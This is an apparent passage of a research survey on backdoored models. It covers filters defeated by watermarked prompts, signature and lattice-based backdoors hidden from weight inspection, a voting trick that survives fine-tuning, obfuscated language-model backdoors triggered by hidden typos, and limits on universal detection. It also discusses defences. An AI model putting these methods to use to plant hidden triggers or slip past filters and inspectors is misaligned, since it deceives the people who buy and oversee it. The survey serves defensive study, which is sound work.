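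A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if the attacker can put a watermark in the prompt, a hidden statistical pattern that only someone with the key can detect. The model has the same key and misbehaves when it detects the watermark. The result covers only edits that leave the watermark detectable, so a filter that rewrites prompts more heavily might still remove it.

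Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no filter outside a model can guarantee safety for every possible untrusted model. They draw broader conclusions than the theorems support, namely that such filters can't make a model safe and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. A company that filters a model it trained itself, and whose internals it can examine, is in a better position than the defender in the proofs.

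### Backdoors that need a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to sell guaranteed approvals without the bank noticing. It can do this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check.

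As a toy example, suppose the main details of a loan application are summarized by the number 5. The firm's secret key is 7, and its public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the application, the firm calculates 5⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14. It tells the customer to put 14 in digits that hardly matter, such as the last two digits of the loan amount. The classifier contains the public key. It cubes 14 to get 2,744 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the number for the application, so the classifier approves the loan.

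An application without a valid signature gets the normal decision. In general, if h is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where w is the main part of the application, y is a digit that encodes the decision the firm wants, and σ is the part that can hold a signature.

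Anyone could break the toy version by trying all 33 possible remainders. Real signature schemes are more elaborate, and forging a signature would take an impossible amount of computing. The bank could therefore query the classifier for years and never find an application on which it differs from the honest one. Customers who buy one approval can't use it to make another, because each signature fits only one application. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on them.

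This backdoor has a weakness, since the signature check is part of the network and someone who inspects the weights may notice it. For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore constructed another backdoor that even inspection can't reveal. One of these methods, random Fourier features, produces a network with a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

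The numbers in g_i and b_i are random, and training determines only the final weights w_i. A dishonest firm picks a secret list of numbers, s, and draws each g_i so that g_i · s is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding s to an application then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum, and therefore the decision.

Without s, no efficient test can distinguish these g_i from ordinary random numbers, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The firm can use the bank's training procedure and data without changing either, as long as it controls the random numbers. The drawback for the firm is that anyone who compares an original application with its altered version learns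 s and can alter other applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result for two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

Researchers have shown that later training won't necessarily remove a backdoor. In a network whose units output only 0 or 1, an attacker can install three copies of the network and have them vote. A small change to any one weight can affect at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and training by gradient descent changes nothing. An inspector would probably notice the three copies, but an owner who only fine-tuned the network would keep the backdoor.

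### The extension to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the result on weight inspection to any training method, provided that the developer scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled program came from.

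The backdoor opens when the input contains a secret seed. A generator stretches the seed into a longer number, which the program compares with a number stored in its code. In the backdoored program, the stored number comes from a real seed. If it were replaced with a truly random number, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the backdoor could never open and the program would behave exactly like a clean one. Obfuscation would then make this altered program indistinguishable from a clean one. Since nobody can efficiently tell the generator's output from a random number either, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored program from the clean one.

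For a language model, the attacker packages an honest model with a malicious one, and the seed switches between them. A prompt has no equivalent of the digits that hardly matter in a loan application, so the attacker needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in text without changing its apparent meaning. Kalavasis and colleagues give deliberate typing errors as an illustration, but they assume a suitable function exists rather than building one. They also assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The language-model version leaves out the signature, so people who see a triggered prompt may be able to make their own.

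The biggest assumption is that honest developers also obfuscate their models in this way. If they don't, the obfuscation itself is a warning sign, and a buyer can refuse the model. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They also mention a simple defence against the typing errors, having another language model correct each prompt first, though an attacker could respond by hiding the message differently.

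### No detector for every backdoor

The cryptographic proofs assume that the detector has limited computing power. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) instead assume that it has limited data. They prove that, without assumptions about how the attacker works, no single detector can recognise every backdoor in every kind of data unless the alphabet, the set of all possible training examples, is very small. If the alphabet is infinite, every detector does no better than a coin toss on some combination of data and backdoor.

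The result holds even if the detector receives the whole training set and an exact description of clean data. The difficulty resembles the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a huge set of possible examples, and poisoned ones are spread evenly over a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of that set. Either way, the detector receives random-looking examples, all different at first, and gets no useful information until some repeat. If the secret part contains K possible examples, this takes about √K draws.

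Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum number of training examples a universal detector would need for a 10% error rate if clean and poisoned data can overlap very slightly.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | over 10⁶ | at least 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | over 10¹³ | at least 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | over 10²¹ | at least 10⁹ |
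| MNIST (handwritten digits), in black and white | about 10²³⁶ | at least 10¹¹⁶ |

MNIST has 70,000 images. Text is much worse, since there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000.

For small alphabets, they also prove that detection is possible. If α is the allowed error rate, |X| the size of the alphabet, N the number of training examples, γ the poisoned share and β the allowed overlap, a good enough detector exists whenever

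$$\alpha > 2|X| \exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|X|^2}\right)$$

About 27,000 training examples are enough for a detector that can examine the training data if there are ten possible examples, a tenth of the data is poisoned, and the error rate and overlap are the same as in the table.

The impossibility result is about detectors that must work for every data distribution, including ones unlike any real images or text. It also defines a backdoor as any sufficiently different distribution of poisoned data, whether or not the trained model misbehaves. A useful backdoor, however, has to teach the model a rule, and that rule may leave evidence. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They advise designers to state what they assume about the data or the attacker, and to expect the attacker to adapt.

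A detector that examines two-dimensional data along one direction illustrates the advice. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of half the examples and shifts the points so that their distribution along that direction stays the same. This moves the trained classifier's decision boundary, but the detector's statistical test finds nothing unusual in 150 examples.

### How far the proofs explain the experiments

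Most of the failures in the experiments did not require cryptography. Injections written like routine office notes got past the text classifiers, and many errors in static tests came from training data and thresholds, which developers can change. The attacker who defeated one of the backdoor scanners did so by training against its score.

A few attacks do resemble those in the proofs. The injections that defeated known-answer detection behaved differently during the check than afterwards, much as Cohen's imaginary virus reacts to its detector. Customers who teach a model a private code through fine-tuning create something like the shared key in Ball and colleagues' proofs. But those codes were far weaker than real encryption, and some detectors still caught the harmful requests.

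The closest match to the attacks these theorems describe is the fine-tuning attack that hid answers in the choice between natural wordings, but even that left a pattern across many examples. Developers could therefore fix many of the failures in this field without contradicting any theorem, although the theorems rule out a detector that works against every attack.

### What the proofs leave open

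Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Such a filter takes a lot of compute, and running it only on suspicious prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because a weaker filter would have to select those prompts and would miss the ones with hidden requests. An activation probe is more promising because the model has to decrypt a hidden request before answering it, though an obfuscated model might still conceal the request.

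The constructions by Ball et al., Goldwasser et al. and Kalavasis et al. all need a dishonest model builder. Someone who can only add bad examples to the training data has much less power, and Goldwasser et al. think existing statistical defences would probably expose a backdoor planted that way. A bank that outsources only the computing could supply the random numbers itself and require a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training, and the proof wouldn't help a bank that relies on the firm's expertise to design the procedure.

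Limiting what the attacker can change also helps. If the bank rounded every loan amount to the nearest thousand, the last two digits could no longer carry the number 14. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general version, in which the bank adds random noise to several copies of an application and averages the classifier's answers. This neutralises any backdoor that depends on a small enough change. The defence fails if the firm knows how much noise to expect and builds a backdoor that needs a larger change. Too much noise also makes the classifier useless for honest customers.

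Reliable records of who trained a model, on what data and with which code would let a buyer avoid some of these detection problems. The buyer could judge the people involved instead of searching billions of weights for a backdoor that may be impossible to find. The records must cover the training itself, not just the finished file. Even then, an honest developer may have collected poisoned data from the web without noticing.
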